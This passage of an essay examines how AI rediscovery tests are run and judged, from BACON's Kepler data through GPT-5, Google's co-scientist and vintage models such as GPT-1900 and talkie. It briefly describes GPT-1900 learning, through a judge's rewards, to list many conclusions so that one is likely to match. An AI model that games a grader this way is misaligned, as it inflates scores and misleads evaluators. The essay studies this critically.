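| Mercury | 0.387 | 87.96 | 4.401 | 1.704 | 7.50 |
| Venus | 0.722 | 224.23 | 3.222 | 2.328 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.26 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 687.58 | 2.218 | 3.382 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.49 | 1.200 | 6.250 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765.27 | 0.887 | 8.460 | 7.50 |

1. P rises with D, so BACON.4 computes the ratio D/P. This is not constant: it falls from 4.401 for Mercury to 0.887 for Saturn.
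2. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. This rises from 1.704 to 8.460.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets D³/P². For Mercury, 4.401 × 1.704 is 7.50, and for Saturn, 0.887 × 8.460 is also 7.50.
4. The new column is constant, so the program proposes that D³/P² has the same value for every planet, which is Kepler's law.

The fit is suspiciously good. The last column, calculated to four figures from the original numbers, is 7.500 for five planets and 7.496 for the Earth. Accurate measurements would give Mercury, Venus and Mars almost exactly the Earth's value, so the original numbers look as if someone calculated them from the law or adjusted them to fit it. Simon and colleagues described them only as data that Kepler might have gathered.

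Albrecht Heeffer, a historian of science at Ghent University, compared BACON's data with the historical record. His *Models of Scientific Discovery* lists the distances that Kepler was using in 1618. With those distances and modern values for the periods, the last column ranges from about 7.43 for Saturn to 7.55 for Mercury. BACON would accept these values as constant only if its programmers had allowed a large enough margin of error.

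An earlier version, BACON.1, worked with three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. BACON's developers acknowledged that they had contrived these numbers to fit Kepler's law. Heeffer points out that a quadratic equation, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10, fits them equally well. A fourth planet at distance 16 would distinguish the two, because its period would be 64 under Kepler's law and 69 under the quadratic. BACON.1 had no fourth planet and still produced Kepler's law, which Heeffer takes as evidence that the developers had set up the rules to find it.

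BACON's developers do not seem to have designed its rules for Kepler's third law alone, because BACON.4, with a few more rules of the same general kind, also recovered Ohm's law, the ideal gas law and several laws of chemistry. But they did choose rules that favour ratios and products, and the laws they reported recovering have that form.

The same kind of rule can also lead to a false law. Simon and colleagues describe how BACON.4, given measurements of 0.0446 for hydrogen, 0.715 for oxygen and 0.625 for nitrogen, would find that the oxygen and nitrogen values are 16 and 14 times the hydrogen value. This is the pattern behind Prout's hypothesis that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. The hypothesis is false, because chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5. If testers use only laws that scientists still accept, they won't find out how often a program proposes false ones.

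### Who chose the columns?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected to the table of data BACON was given. They argued that much AI research skips the process of making sense of complex data, because researchers write the representation by hand and leave the program only the last step. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, while BACON received two neat columns. Chalmers and colleagues said its developers had inadvertently relied on hindsight by presenting the data this way.

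The sine law of refraction is a clear example. It states that when light passes from one material into another, the sines of its angles to the perpendicular on each side keep a fixed ratio. BACON.4 received the sines rather than the angles, so one division was enough to find the law. A later version received the lengths of two sides of a triangle instead, but Heeffer notes that their ratio is the sine.

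Ptolemy's table of angles, which scholars relied on for many centuries, would have led the program to the wrong law. For light passing from air into water, it pairs angles of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees with 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The second set rises by 7.5, 7 and then 6.5 degrees, so each step is half a degree smaller than the last. Heeffer shows that a quadratic fits the whole table exactly, so a program that looked for such formulas in the historical data would have found the quadratic.

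The objection is less decisive for Kepler's third law, at least if it means that choosing the variables was most of the discovery. Heeffer's account suggests that Kepler had chosen the right two variables, distance and period, and looked for a relation between them for many years before he found the law. By his own report, he had spent seventeen years on the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe when he found it in 1618. He first thought of it on 8 March, rejected it after a calculation, and returned to it on 15 May. However, BACON was given the planets' distances from the Sun, which astronomers couldn't measure directly and had to calculate from observed angles, using a model with the Sun at the centre.

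Heeffer also doubts that Kepler worked the way BACON did. Kepler believed that God had ordered the universe by geometry and musical harmony, and he usually started with a mathematical proportion and checked it against the observations. No one knows how he arrived at the third law, but Heeffer thinks he probably did it the same way. This is a good objection to BACON as an explanation of Kepler's thinking, but it would not matter in a rediscovery test, where a system may reach the target by any method.

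Simon's group had answered part of the objection in advance. Simon and colleagues wrote in 1981 that scientific discovery is not a single activity. Scientists design experiments, invent instruments, gather data, look for regularities and build theories, and the group meant BACON to model only some of this. In their 1987 book, Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Zytkow guessed that finding laws in data takes only 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. Langley and Zytkow also conceded that BACON is given its variables and suggested values for them, and that it does not adapt its experiments to what it observes. Zytkow's later program FAHRENHEIT went a little further by making extra measurements to find where a law stops holding.

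Their reply suggests that other programs could take over the earlier steps. Chalmers and colleagues rejected one version of this idea, in which a separate "representation module" prepares the data and passes them to a program like BACON. They argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle. Presumably a scientist's view of which facts are relevant changes as the explanation develops, so nobody could finish the table before the search for a law began.

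The group's reply is a reasonable defence of BACON as a model of how people find patterns in numbers. The group's further claim, that BACON.4 had faced the same sorts of data as the original scientists, is much harder to defend. *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* argues that any verdict on such programs depends on what "actually making discoveries" means. BACON recovered the formula that fits two given columns of numbers, but it did not attempt to decide what to measure or how to express it. Whether it rediscovered the target advance therefore depends on whether the advance includes those decisions.

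### Kepler's numbers without the planets

Simon had also tested whether people could do what BACON did. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, asked 14 participants to find a law that summarised a set of numbers. The numbers were equivalent to Kepler's distances and periods, but the participants did not know their source, and the variables had no meaningful labels. The researchers tape-recorded the participants as they worked.

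Four of the 14 participants found Kepler's law, in the form that the period varies as the distance to the power 3/2, and a fifth participant came very close. The success rate is therefore 29%, or 36% if the near-miss counts. With so few participants, the rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Qin and Simon also used the recordings to study in detail how the participants searched, and the participants' heuristics resembled BACON's.

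The missing labels make it unlikely that the four simply remembered the law from a physics lesson. Their success supports Simon's claim that finding the formula takes no special genius once someone has supplied the right numbers. Chalmers and colleagues could also cite it as evidence that most of Kepler's difficulty was elsewhere, since several people managed this step in a laboratory. But the participants had other advantages over Kepler. They knew that the numbers followed some law, and a modern education had probably made formulas with powers familiar to them.

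All 14 participants were given the two variables, so the experiment can't show how much that helped. To measure it, a researcher could give one group the two columns and another group a table of ten columns, which contains 45 possible pairs. The difference between the groups' success rates would be the hint gain from having the variables chosen for them. Recent experiments with language models make similar comparisons by varying what the prompt reveals.

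## Researchers who test a model on their own results

A scientist who has just made a discovery can run a rediscovery test in an afternoon by asking a model the question it answers and comparing the model's answer with the result. If the result is unpublished or very recent, the model can't have learned it in training. The scientist also understands the subject better than almost any other grader. But the scientist chooses the problem, writes the prompt, decides whether to try again and grades the output, all while knowing the answer.

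Two well-documented sets of such tests date from 2025. One used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and the other used Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects short accounts by individual researchers, and its opening chapter presents three cases as independent rediscoveries.

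### A correct proof of a weaker bound

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro on a theorem by other researchers about gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each step is the local slope multiplied by a fixed number η, the step size. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, the method converges if η is below 2/L, where L measures how fast the slope can change. The paper Bubeck chose addresses a new question about this old method, namely when each step lowers the function by no more than the step before.

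In the first version of the paper, its authors proved that this always happens if η is at most 1/L and that it can fail if η is above 1.75/L, but they left the step sizes in between unresolved. In the second version, they proved that the guarantee holds up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave the model the first version to see whether it could reach the second version's result.

Bubeck attached the paper and asked, "Can you improve the condition on the step-size in Theorem 1?", adding that the model should not introduce further assumptions. After about 18 minutes, the model returned a proof that the guarantee holds for step-sizes up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct. He also read the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web, where it could have found the second version.

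The proof is short. Call the drop in the function at one step D₁ and the drop at the next step D₂. The model used one standard inequality to show that D₁ can't be too small and another to show that D₂ can't be too large. It subtracted one from the other, applied a third standard inequality about how slopes change, and arrived at

D₁ − D₂ ≥ (1.5/L − η) × (change in slope)²

The right-hand side cannot be negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so D₂ is never larger than D₁. Above 1.5/L, this inequality no longer settles whether D₂ can exceed D₁. The human authors extended the result to larger η by weighting several inequalities so that certain terms cancelled.

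Bubeck says the model, with its weaker bound, went roughly half-way to the second version's result. Measured by the bound itself, it went two thirds of the way, from 1/L to 1.5/L when the target was 1.75/L. Neither figure means much, because the second version settled the question by reaching the limit. The model's proof leaves every step size between 1.5/L and 1.75/L undecided, and it lacks the weighting that made the full result possible. As a rediscovery of the second version, it is a near-miss. It is also a correct theorem that improves on the paper the model had read, and it would have been new if the authors had never revised that paper.

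The first version is not a hint as defined earlier, because the authors also had it when they wrote the second. But it did supply the question, which Bubeck considers new, and the upper limit of 1.75/L. Bubeck also knew the bound could be improved, whereas someone working on an open problem may spend weeks trying to improve a bound that is already the best possible. He estimates that some experts could have found the 1.5/L proof in hours and that most would have needed a few days.

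Bubeck adds that OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for a few hours, derived the full 1.75/L bound from the question alone. That would be a complete rediscovery of the answer, although the models were given the question. But he reports this in one sentence, without a transcript or the number of attempts, so there is much less evidence for it than for the weaker result.

### The black hole and the warm-up

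Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University who later joined OpenAI, tested a model on his own work. He had published three new symmetries of an equation that describes how a rotating black hole responds to tides. These Lie point symmetries are continuous changes of the variables, such as a shift or a rescaling, that turn every solution of the equation into another solution.

Bubeck and colleagues print his prompts, which refer to the equations by number. In them, (I.1) is the black-hole equation and (I.2) is the same equation in flat space, with no black hole.

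| Session | Prompt | Thinking time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "What are the Lie point symmetries of the PDE (I.1)?" | 5 min 13 s | Wrong: only trivial scalings exist |
| Second | "What are the Lie point symmetries of (I.2)?" | 10 min 27 s | Correct |
| Second, continued | "What are the Lie point symmetries of (I.1)?" | 18 min 9 s | Correct: all three |

The final answer is easy to grade, because anyone with enough patience can substitute the three formulas into the equation and check that they work. Hindsight bias can't make a wrong formula pass that check, so any doubt about this case concerns the help the model received.

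The warm-up was closely related to the target. The substitution ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x turns the black-hole equation exactly into the flat-space equation, where r is the distance from the black hole, x is the cosine of the angle from its axis, M is its mass, a is its spin and Δ = r² − 2Mr + a². Someone who knows this substitution can translate the three flat-space symmetries to the black hole. Lupsasca suggests that the model may have used a map of this kind, though he lists other possibilities. The model still had to find the map, or do equivalent work, and then write out some complicated formulas.

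Lupsasca could have looked up the flat-space symmetries himself, so the warm-up contained nothing new to the field. The hint was the choice to set that problem after the model had failed. Latent Space's podcast episode *Doing Vibe Physics* credits the idea to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who pushed for another try. Physicists often start with a simpler case, so someone without the answer might have done the same. But that person might also have believed the model when it reported that there was nothing to find, whereas Lupsasca and Chen knew it was wrong.

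Lupsasca writes openly that "scaffolding mattered" and that the model appears to have needed the warm-up. Later accounts are less complete. OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) describes him handing over the equation "with minimal guidance" and getting the symmetries back after about 18 minutes. It mentions neither the failure nor the warm-up. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* also omits them and gives a time of less than 30 minutes, which fits the combined time of the two successful prompts. It names the model as GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5 Pro. Latent Space describes the failure and the warm-up, but gives eleven minutes for the successful run.

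"Minimal guidance" is defensible if it refers to the amount of text, since the warm-up was a single short question, and Lupsasca himself writes of "minimal domain scaffolding". But the model failed once without the warm-up and succeeded once with it, while anyone who read only OpenAI's article would count a single attempt that succeeded without help.

Even with that record, we can't tell whether the warm-up made the difference, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If GPT-5 Pro solved the black-hole problem half the time with or without a warm-up, a failure followed by a success would still occur in one of every four pairs of attempts. To measure the hint gain, someone would have to run the problem many times both with and without the warm-up.

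### What an immunologist already knew

Derya Unutmaz of the Jackson Laboratory contributed a case that is harder to classify. Years earlier, his group had briefly treated human T cells, a type of immune cell, with 2-deoxy-D-glucose (2-DG), a compound that resembles glucose and blocks its use. Two weeks later, the cultures contained many more Th17 cells, which promote inflammation. The two obvious explanations were that 2-DG deprives cells of energy and that it disrupts glycosylation, the process by which cells attach sugar chains to their proteins. To distinguish between them, the group added mannose, a sugar that restores the chains without restoring the use of glucose. Mannose removed most or all of the effect, which pointed to glycosylation.

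Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro an unpublished figure from the original experiment and used a long prompt to ask for possible mechanisms and follow-up experiments. The model proposed four mechanisms. It put disrupted glycosylation first and suggested that this would weaken the cells' response to IL-2, a growth signal. The first follow-up experiment on its list included the mannose test.

Unutmaz reports that his group's mannose result matched the model's prediction exactly. But the passage he quotes is a conditional statement that glycosylation is the cause if mannose reverses the effect and drugs that block only the use of glucose fail to reproduce it. It counts as a prediction mainly because glycosylation came first among the four mechanisms. He also acknowledges that his group had described the mannose experiment in a preprint, so the model may have been exposed to it.

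The proposal about IL-2 is a new hypothesis rather than a rediscovery. Unutmaz says that it had not occurred to his group, and they have not done the experiments that would test it. There was therefore no known answer to compare it with, only his expert opinion that it made clear biological sense "in retrospect".

Leakage is a smaller worry in the last part of the case because Unutmaz's group had not published the result. He asked how 2-DG treatment would affect T cells engineered to kill cancer cells, and the model predicted that they would kill more cancer cells, as his group had already found. He calls the prediction nearly perfect. However, there were only three broad possibilities (more killing, less, or no change), and he had just shown the model data in which 2-DG reduced two proteins that hold T cells back. The model also predicted that killing would be similar or slightly lower after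 one day and higher over three. This more specific forecast would be a better test, but Unutmaz judged only the overall increase.

These three accounts appear under the same heading, yet only Lupsasca's describes a complete match with a known result.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The best-known case comes from José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London who study phage-inducible chromosomal islands, stretches of DNA in bacteria that spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a protein shell, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Capsid-forming islands (cf-PICIs) make their own shells but must get tails from phages. A tail usually works only on certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs are found in different species.

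The Imperial group had found that a cf-PICI can combine its shell with tails from a variety of phages, and that each kind of tail gives it access to different hosts. The group had not yet published this when Google offered access to the co-scientist. Levey explains in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they chose a question they had already answered because a new hypothesis could have taken years to check.

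In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, published in Cell, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) asked an AI system how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. The system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use diverse phage tails to expand their host range. The experimental findings appeared in a separate Cell paper, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*.

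The system received much more than the question. Levey lists web search, research papers, databases and "private documents submitted manually" among its sources. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the researchers supplied an introduction and a reference list but withheld the results because they had a patent pending. The reference list is a hint, like the bibliographies in *Reconstruction*.

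One of the supplied papers came close to the answer. New Scientist, as quoted by brianpeiris on the online forum Lemmy, reported that the system had received the group's own 2023 paper on how these elements take phage tails to spread in nature. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. New Scientist suggested that the system may have reached the right answer because it missed this apparent restriction. On this view, the system had everything it needed and did not produce an entirely new idea.

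Penadés largely agreed about the earlier work. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, and he credited the system with putting the bits together.

The objection works against the claim that the system had an entirely new idea. It is weaker against the claim of rediscovery, because the Imperial researchers also had their 2023 paper and still took time to get past the restriction. But the paper did make the step smaller. The use of phage tails was already known and the question was how the elements reach new species, so the system only had to propose that the tails could come from a wider range of phages. That step may look easy only in hindsight, but it is much smaller than the question "how do these elements spread?" suggests. The researchers could have measured how much the paper helped by running the system again without it.

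Here too, the grade depends on what the reference statement includes. The top hypothesis matches the statement "cf-PICIs use diverse phage tails to reach new hosts". If the statement also includes the discovery that cf-PICIs pick up tails outside the cell, a grader would have to look for that separately. Gottweis and colleagues do not mention that discovery in their summary of the match.

The co-scientist ranks its own hypotheses by setting them against each other in simulated debates and adjusting their ratings after each debate, much as chess players are rated. This strengthens the test, because nobody who knew the answer had to search a long list for the best match. Whether to count a match further down such a list is a separate problem that arises in many benchmarks.

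The people who made the discovery judged the match. Gottweis and colleagues, who include Google and Imperial researchers, assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses. Penadés and Costa also co-wrote *Accelerating scientific discovery with co-scientist*, the Nature paper that presents the system. Maria Liakata, a researcher in natural language processing, told Horizons that the study was "more of a showcase paper".

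None of this shows they judged wrongly, and the central claim is simple enough that most phage biologists would probably recognise it. But blinding to the answer would have been easy, since outside biologists could have summarised the five hypotheses before the result was public.

*Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion, quotes Penadés as saying that the other four hypotheses all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. An expert who finds all five hypotheses plausible can't tell from plausibility alone which one is right. Penadés could single out the top one because he had the experimental result.

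As with Lupsasca's test, others who retold the story tended to leave out the conditions. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, the page for a podcast episode with Penadés and Costa, says the system reached the hypothesis "entirely on its own". BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* stresses that the group's hypothesis was unpublished, which was true of the final version but not of the work that led up to it. The headline's comparison is also uneven, because the scientists spent part of those years on experiments that established the mechanism, while the system only proposed it and had the group's 2023 paper to work from.

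### Why a success is not a success rate

Each of these reports can establish that something is possible. GPT-5 Pro did produce the three black-hole symmetries under the conditions described, so a language model can do this. The claim has to include those conditions, so in this case it should mention the warm-up.

A case report can't establish how often such a test would succeed. Even if the case were chosen at random, one success in one test would give a usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 2.5% to 100%. These cases are not chosen at random, because researchers are likely to pick problems they can state in a few lines and whose answers they can recognise quickly. They are also more likely to write up a success than a failure. If 30 researchers each ran one test with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 79% chance of at least one success to report.

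Bubeck states that this was his first experiment of the kind and that he tried no other paper, so readers can rule out that he tested twenty papers and reported the best one. They still don't know how many other people ran tests that never reached the collection. Published accounts seem to mention failures mostly when a success followed. Examples include Lupsasca's failed prompt and a problem that ChatGPT "just fumbled", as the physicist Andrew Strominger told Harvard Gazette, but on which a later model succeeded.

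Only the discoverers can set the test while a result is secret, but they don't have to run every part of it. They could write the question and seal a reference statement, then let a colleague who doesn't know the answer talk to the model, decide when to stop and choose the final output. In Lupsasca's case, that colleague would have had to decide whether to believe the model's first answer. The discoverers could also put the same question to other models, as Gottweis and colleagues did, because a prompt that gives the answer away should help those models too.

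These tests are now difficult to repeat because the results are public, and newer models may have been trained on them and on detailed accounts of how earlier models were tested. A secret result is a clean test only until its discoverers publish it. Researchers who train a model only on old texts don't have this limitation, because they can ask it the same historical question as often as they like.

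## Models trained only on old texts

A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. If the training data contains no later text, the model can't have memorised a later discovery, so a tester can ask about it without hiding a paper or disguising famous names. Michael Hla built one such model, GPT-1900, to see whether nineteenth-century physics was enough for a first step towards quantum theory or relativity. His *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) describes the model, which has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text.

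This model is small by current standards, so a failure would be weak evidence about what larger vintage models could do. The project is interesting for its apparent successes and for how Hla tried to find out whether they were real.

### What GPT-1900 had read

Hla trained GPT-1900 first on general old text, then on physics texts, then on example conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. He has released many versions under the account mhla, each with a short description called a model card, but the cards give inconsistent cutoff dates for the training text.

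Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the base model as trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. But mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* warns that the standard 22-billion-token base "includes some post-1900 data". According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics texts used in the second training stage for version 6 and its successor, version 11, run up to 1905.

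Those five years matter in physics because in December 1900 Max Planck explained the radiation from hot bodies by assuming that matter exchanges energy with it in fixed units proportional to frequency. Hla also trained a model on general text up to 1905, and he notes in *GPT-1905* that it had been exposed to Planck's early work. If the target advance is Einstein's 1905 theory of light, that exposure is fair, because Einstein had read Planck too. But Hla also asks version 6 about the radiation from hot bodies, and the answer to that question may be in the training data.

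Hla has released a separate line of models and tried to exclude all post-1900 text from their training data. Running the same questions on both lines would show how much the extra years of text helped. The model cards don't make clear which line produced the outputs he discusses in *Machina Mirabilis*.

### The answer among the assumptions

Each of Hla's test questions begins with observations that classical physics can't explain. A list of classical assumptions follows, and the model has to say which one must be false. An invented question in this format might read:

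> When ultraviolet light falls on a metal plate, the plate gives off electrons. Brighter light releases more of them but does not make them faster. Assume that (1) energy is conserved, (2) light spreads its energy continuously over a wave, and (3) electrons are held in the metal by electrical forces. Which assumption must be false?

The list of three assumptions is a large hint, because a model that guesses will pick the right one a third of the time. It can then add the word "not" to the second assumption to get "light does not spread its energy continuously", which already sounds like quantum theory. Einstein had no such list, and much of his achievement was to see that the assumption to give up was the continuity of light, which a century of successful experiments had supported.

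The observations given to the model also need dates. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light does not give the electrons more energy. Einstein knew this in 1905, but no text from before 1900 could have contained it. Robert Millikan measured exactly how the electrons' energy rises with the light's frequency only about a decade after Einstein predicted it. A tester who included Millikan's result among the observations would be giving the model part of the theory it is supposed to rediscover.

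### How much of Einstein's theory the answers contain

On the photoelectric effect, the release of electrons from metal by light, GPT-1900 described light as being in "disconnected parts". The model could have been repeating Isaac Newton's theory that light consists of small particles, which was in its training data and was then two centuries old. But anyone who knows about photons will think of them at once when reading the phrase.

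In Einstein's theory, light of frequency ν consists of units with energy hν, where h is Planck's constant. One unit gives all its energy to one electron, which uses an amount W to escape from the metal and leaves with at most hν − W. Brighter light of the same colour has more units, each with the same energy. This explains why faint ultraviolet light can release electrons when bright red light releases none.

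| Component of Einstein's 1905 theory | Newton's particles | The phrase "disconnected parts" |
|---|---|---|
| Light consists of separate units | Yes | Yes |
| The energy of a unit is proportional to the frequency | No | No |
| One unit gives its energy to one electron | No | No |
| Brighter light has more units, with no more energy each | Not stated | No |

The phrase matches Newton's theory as well as Einstein's, so Newton's theory is a good decoy. The phrase also fails to explain the observations, since the "parts" of a brighter beam could just as well be bigger and knock electrons out faster. On Merton's scale, the phrase is an adumbration of Einstein's theory. An output would have to connect the energy of each part with the colour of the light to count as more than that.

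The other example is Einstein's elevator. If a rocket pulls a closed box upwards, far from any planet, a person inside feels pressed to the floor just as if the box were standing on Earth. Einstein concluded that no experiment inside a small box can distinguish gravity from acceleration. General relativity, which he completed in 1915, goes much further and treats gravity as the curvature of space and time by matter and energy. In this theory, a falling object follows the straightest available path, and no force pulls on it.

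GPT-1900 described gravity as pulling on a medium, which Hla read as close to curved spacetime. That reading treats the medium as spacetime and the pull as curvature, but a nineteenth-century text gives little reason for either substitution. Physicists of the time believed that light travelled through a medium, the ether, and Newton had speculated in later editions of his *Opticks* that differences in the density of such a medium might cause gravity. The model's answer still treats gravity as a force that pulls on something, an idea that general relativity abandoned.

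Newtonian physics and general relativity can both predict that gravity bends light, but by different amounts. Johann Georg von Soldner treated light as Newtonian particles and published a calculation in 1804 that the Sun should bend a passing ray by 0.84 seconds of arc. General relativity predicts about twice as much, 1.75. A defender could point out that gravity might bend light if it pulls on the medium that carries it, but predicting bending without the amount wouldn't distinguish general relativity from Newtonian physics.

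The elevator prompt is also a much bigger hint than a list of observations, because the thought experiment is Einstein's own and contains the equivalence principle, his starting point. The prompt therefore gives the system the question, which Hassabis considers harder to find than the solution.

### Hla's checks

Hla checked the outputs by rewording the prompts, removing the list of assumptions or adding irrelevant ones to it, and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to modern and classical wording.

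Rewording tests whether an answer depends on one lucky phrase. Removing the list of assumptions is the more important check, because it can show the hint gain, which is how much the list helped the model. Adding irrelevant assumptions tests whether the model connects the observations with the right assumption. If it does, it should ignore the irrelevant ones. A model that has learned to deny whatever looks most like physics, or whatever comes last, will start denying them.

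Someone still has to interpret the outputs after all three checks. If "disconnected parts" came back after every rewording, that would show that the model produces the phrase reliably, but it would not bring the phrase any closer to Einstein's theory. None of the checks can show whether the model reasoned from the observations or recalled Newton. A prompt about Newton's theory could help. If GPT-1900 described the theory and then explained why it does not account for the photoelectric effect, that would be better evidence of reasoning than the phrase itself.

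Hla's own verdict on the outputs was cautious, and the components above support that caution.

### A modern judge in the training

A modern LLM judge with knowledge of quantum theory and relativity supplied the reward in the reinforcement learning. Its scores passed some of that knowledge to GPT-1900 without showing it any modern physics text, because they indicated which of its answers were closer to correct. Einstein had no such feedback. By the definition used here, the reward is a hint, although it comes during training and does not appear in the prompt.

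How strong a hint the judge's rewards give depends on the training questions. If both the training and the test asked about the photoelectric effect, the model may have learned which answers the judge rewarded. If the training covered other puzzles, the model could have learned only a general tendency to question classical assumptions. Hla names the evaluation set on the card for version 6 but does not explain there how the training questions differ from it.

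As a side effect, the reward also taught the model to list many conclusions. This works well with a judge that gives credit for a correct statement and takes little off for wrong ones. A list of ten conclusions is like ten attempts in one output, so it raises the chance of a match much as pass@10 does. Asking the model for only one conclusion would remove the advantage.

Version 6 has a "physics eval score" of 0.58. The card doesn't give the maximum, the rubric or the judge's name, so the score has no clear meaning on its own. If the maximum is 1 and each question is pass or fail, the model passed 58% of them. If the judge gave partial credit, every answer might have been a little over half right. If the maximum is 5, the score is less than 12% of it. The score can still help rank Hla's versions if he tested them all in the same way. He describes version 11 as the best.

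Even as a ranking, the score is probably a little too high. Hla recorded it at training step 385, which he labels the peak. Scores vary by chance from one checkpoint to the next, so the highest is likely to have benefited from luck. Suppose a model's real level is 0.50 throughout and chance shifts each measurement by a typical 0.05. The highest of ten independent measurements would then average 0.58. Hla also had other versions to choose from, since mhla's *GPT-1900 Drafts* lists four more contradiction models, numbered up to 12, and six trained for "discovery", all without scores. Testing the chosen model once on a new set of questions would correct for both kinds of selection.

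### Measuring surprise

Hla's fourth check needs no reader. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a researcher can write a modern statement and a classical one and compare them directly:

log odds = ln P(modern statement | prompt) − ln P(classical statement | prompt)

A positive value means that the model assigns the modern statement a higher probability. The change in this value when the observations are added to the prompt is more useful than the value itself. Suppose the log odds are −6 without the observations and −2 with them. The model still rates the classical statement about 7 times as likely as the modern one, but the observations have multiplied the odds in favor of the modern statement by about 55.

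This avoids the problem with "disconnected parts", because nobody has to decide what a vague phrase means. The same model, prompt and statements give the same number every time, whereas sampled answers vary. The method can also detect a slight leaning in a model too small to write a coherent argument.

However, it measures the probability of particular words. A model trained on nineteenth-century texts could represent the idea of separate units of light and still give "light quanta" a very low probability, because the expression rarely appears in those texts. Calculating the probability of the idea would mean adding up the probabilities of all the ways of stating it, which nobody can list. The person who writes the two statements also knows the answer, so hindsight can bias the wording instead of the grading. Longer statements are usually less probable than shorter ones, regardless of the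 physics.

A researcher could reduce these problems by writing several versions of each statement in the vocabulary of the 1890s and including decoys, such as Newton's theory or a false theory in which the energy of each unit depends on brightness. If the observations raised the probability of the false theory as much as that of the correct one, the model would only be reacting to the topic.

The largest vintage project its developers knew of when they released it in April 2026 uses a similar measure. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature and calculated how surprising talkie found each one, in bits per byte:

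surprise = −log₂ P(text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Dividing by the length makes short and long descriptions comparable. Small differences in this measure correspond to large differences in probability. For a 100-byte description, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte makes the text about a million times less probable.

Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This would happen if the world gradually became stranger to someone from 1930, but also if only the names and vocabulary changed. A sentence about Sputnik is surprising partly because of the word "Sputnik", and a model that had predicted artificial satellites would still give that word a low probability.

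Leakage may also have shaped the curve. Levine and colleagues filtered the training texts for anachronisms, but talkie still has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This makes events of the 1940s less surprising to the model than they should be, so part of the steep rise in the 1950s could be due to less information having leaked about that decade.

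Levine and colleagues have proposed a test for later inventions but have not yet reported any results. They suggest checking whether a vintage model can arrive at Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the copying process later called xerography. The curve for historical events can't substitute for this test, because a model may find a description of an invention fairly unsurprising and still be unable to invent it.

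Surprise would also be a poor way to compare these three inventions. People had been building and writing about helicopters long before 1930, so a sentence about one would be fairly predictable to talkie even if the model couldn't solve Sikorsky's problems. "Xerography" is a word from the 1940s, so using it would make a sentence more surprising regardless of the idea. A fairer comparison could use talkie's "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues trained on recent web text with the same architecture and amount of computation. If a sentence is hard for both models to predict, it is probably just awkward. A difference in surprise between the models would come from what the later texts added, though this includes vocabulary as well as ideas.

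Levine and colleagues tested talkie and similar models on computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. They gave the models a few examples in Python and 100 attempts per problem, and used software to check the models' programs. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, and their only correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie received a function that shifts each letter of a message forward five places in the alphabet and had to write one that reverses the shift. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

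An automatic check can show that an answer is correct, as the software does for this program, but not what the system understood. Levine and colleagues also say that the program suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is an interpretation, and a one-character change is weak evidence for it, because the model had 100 attempts and swapping the sign is one of the few small edits that leave a working program.

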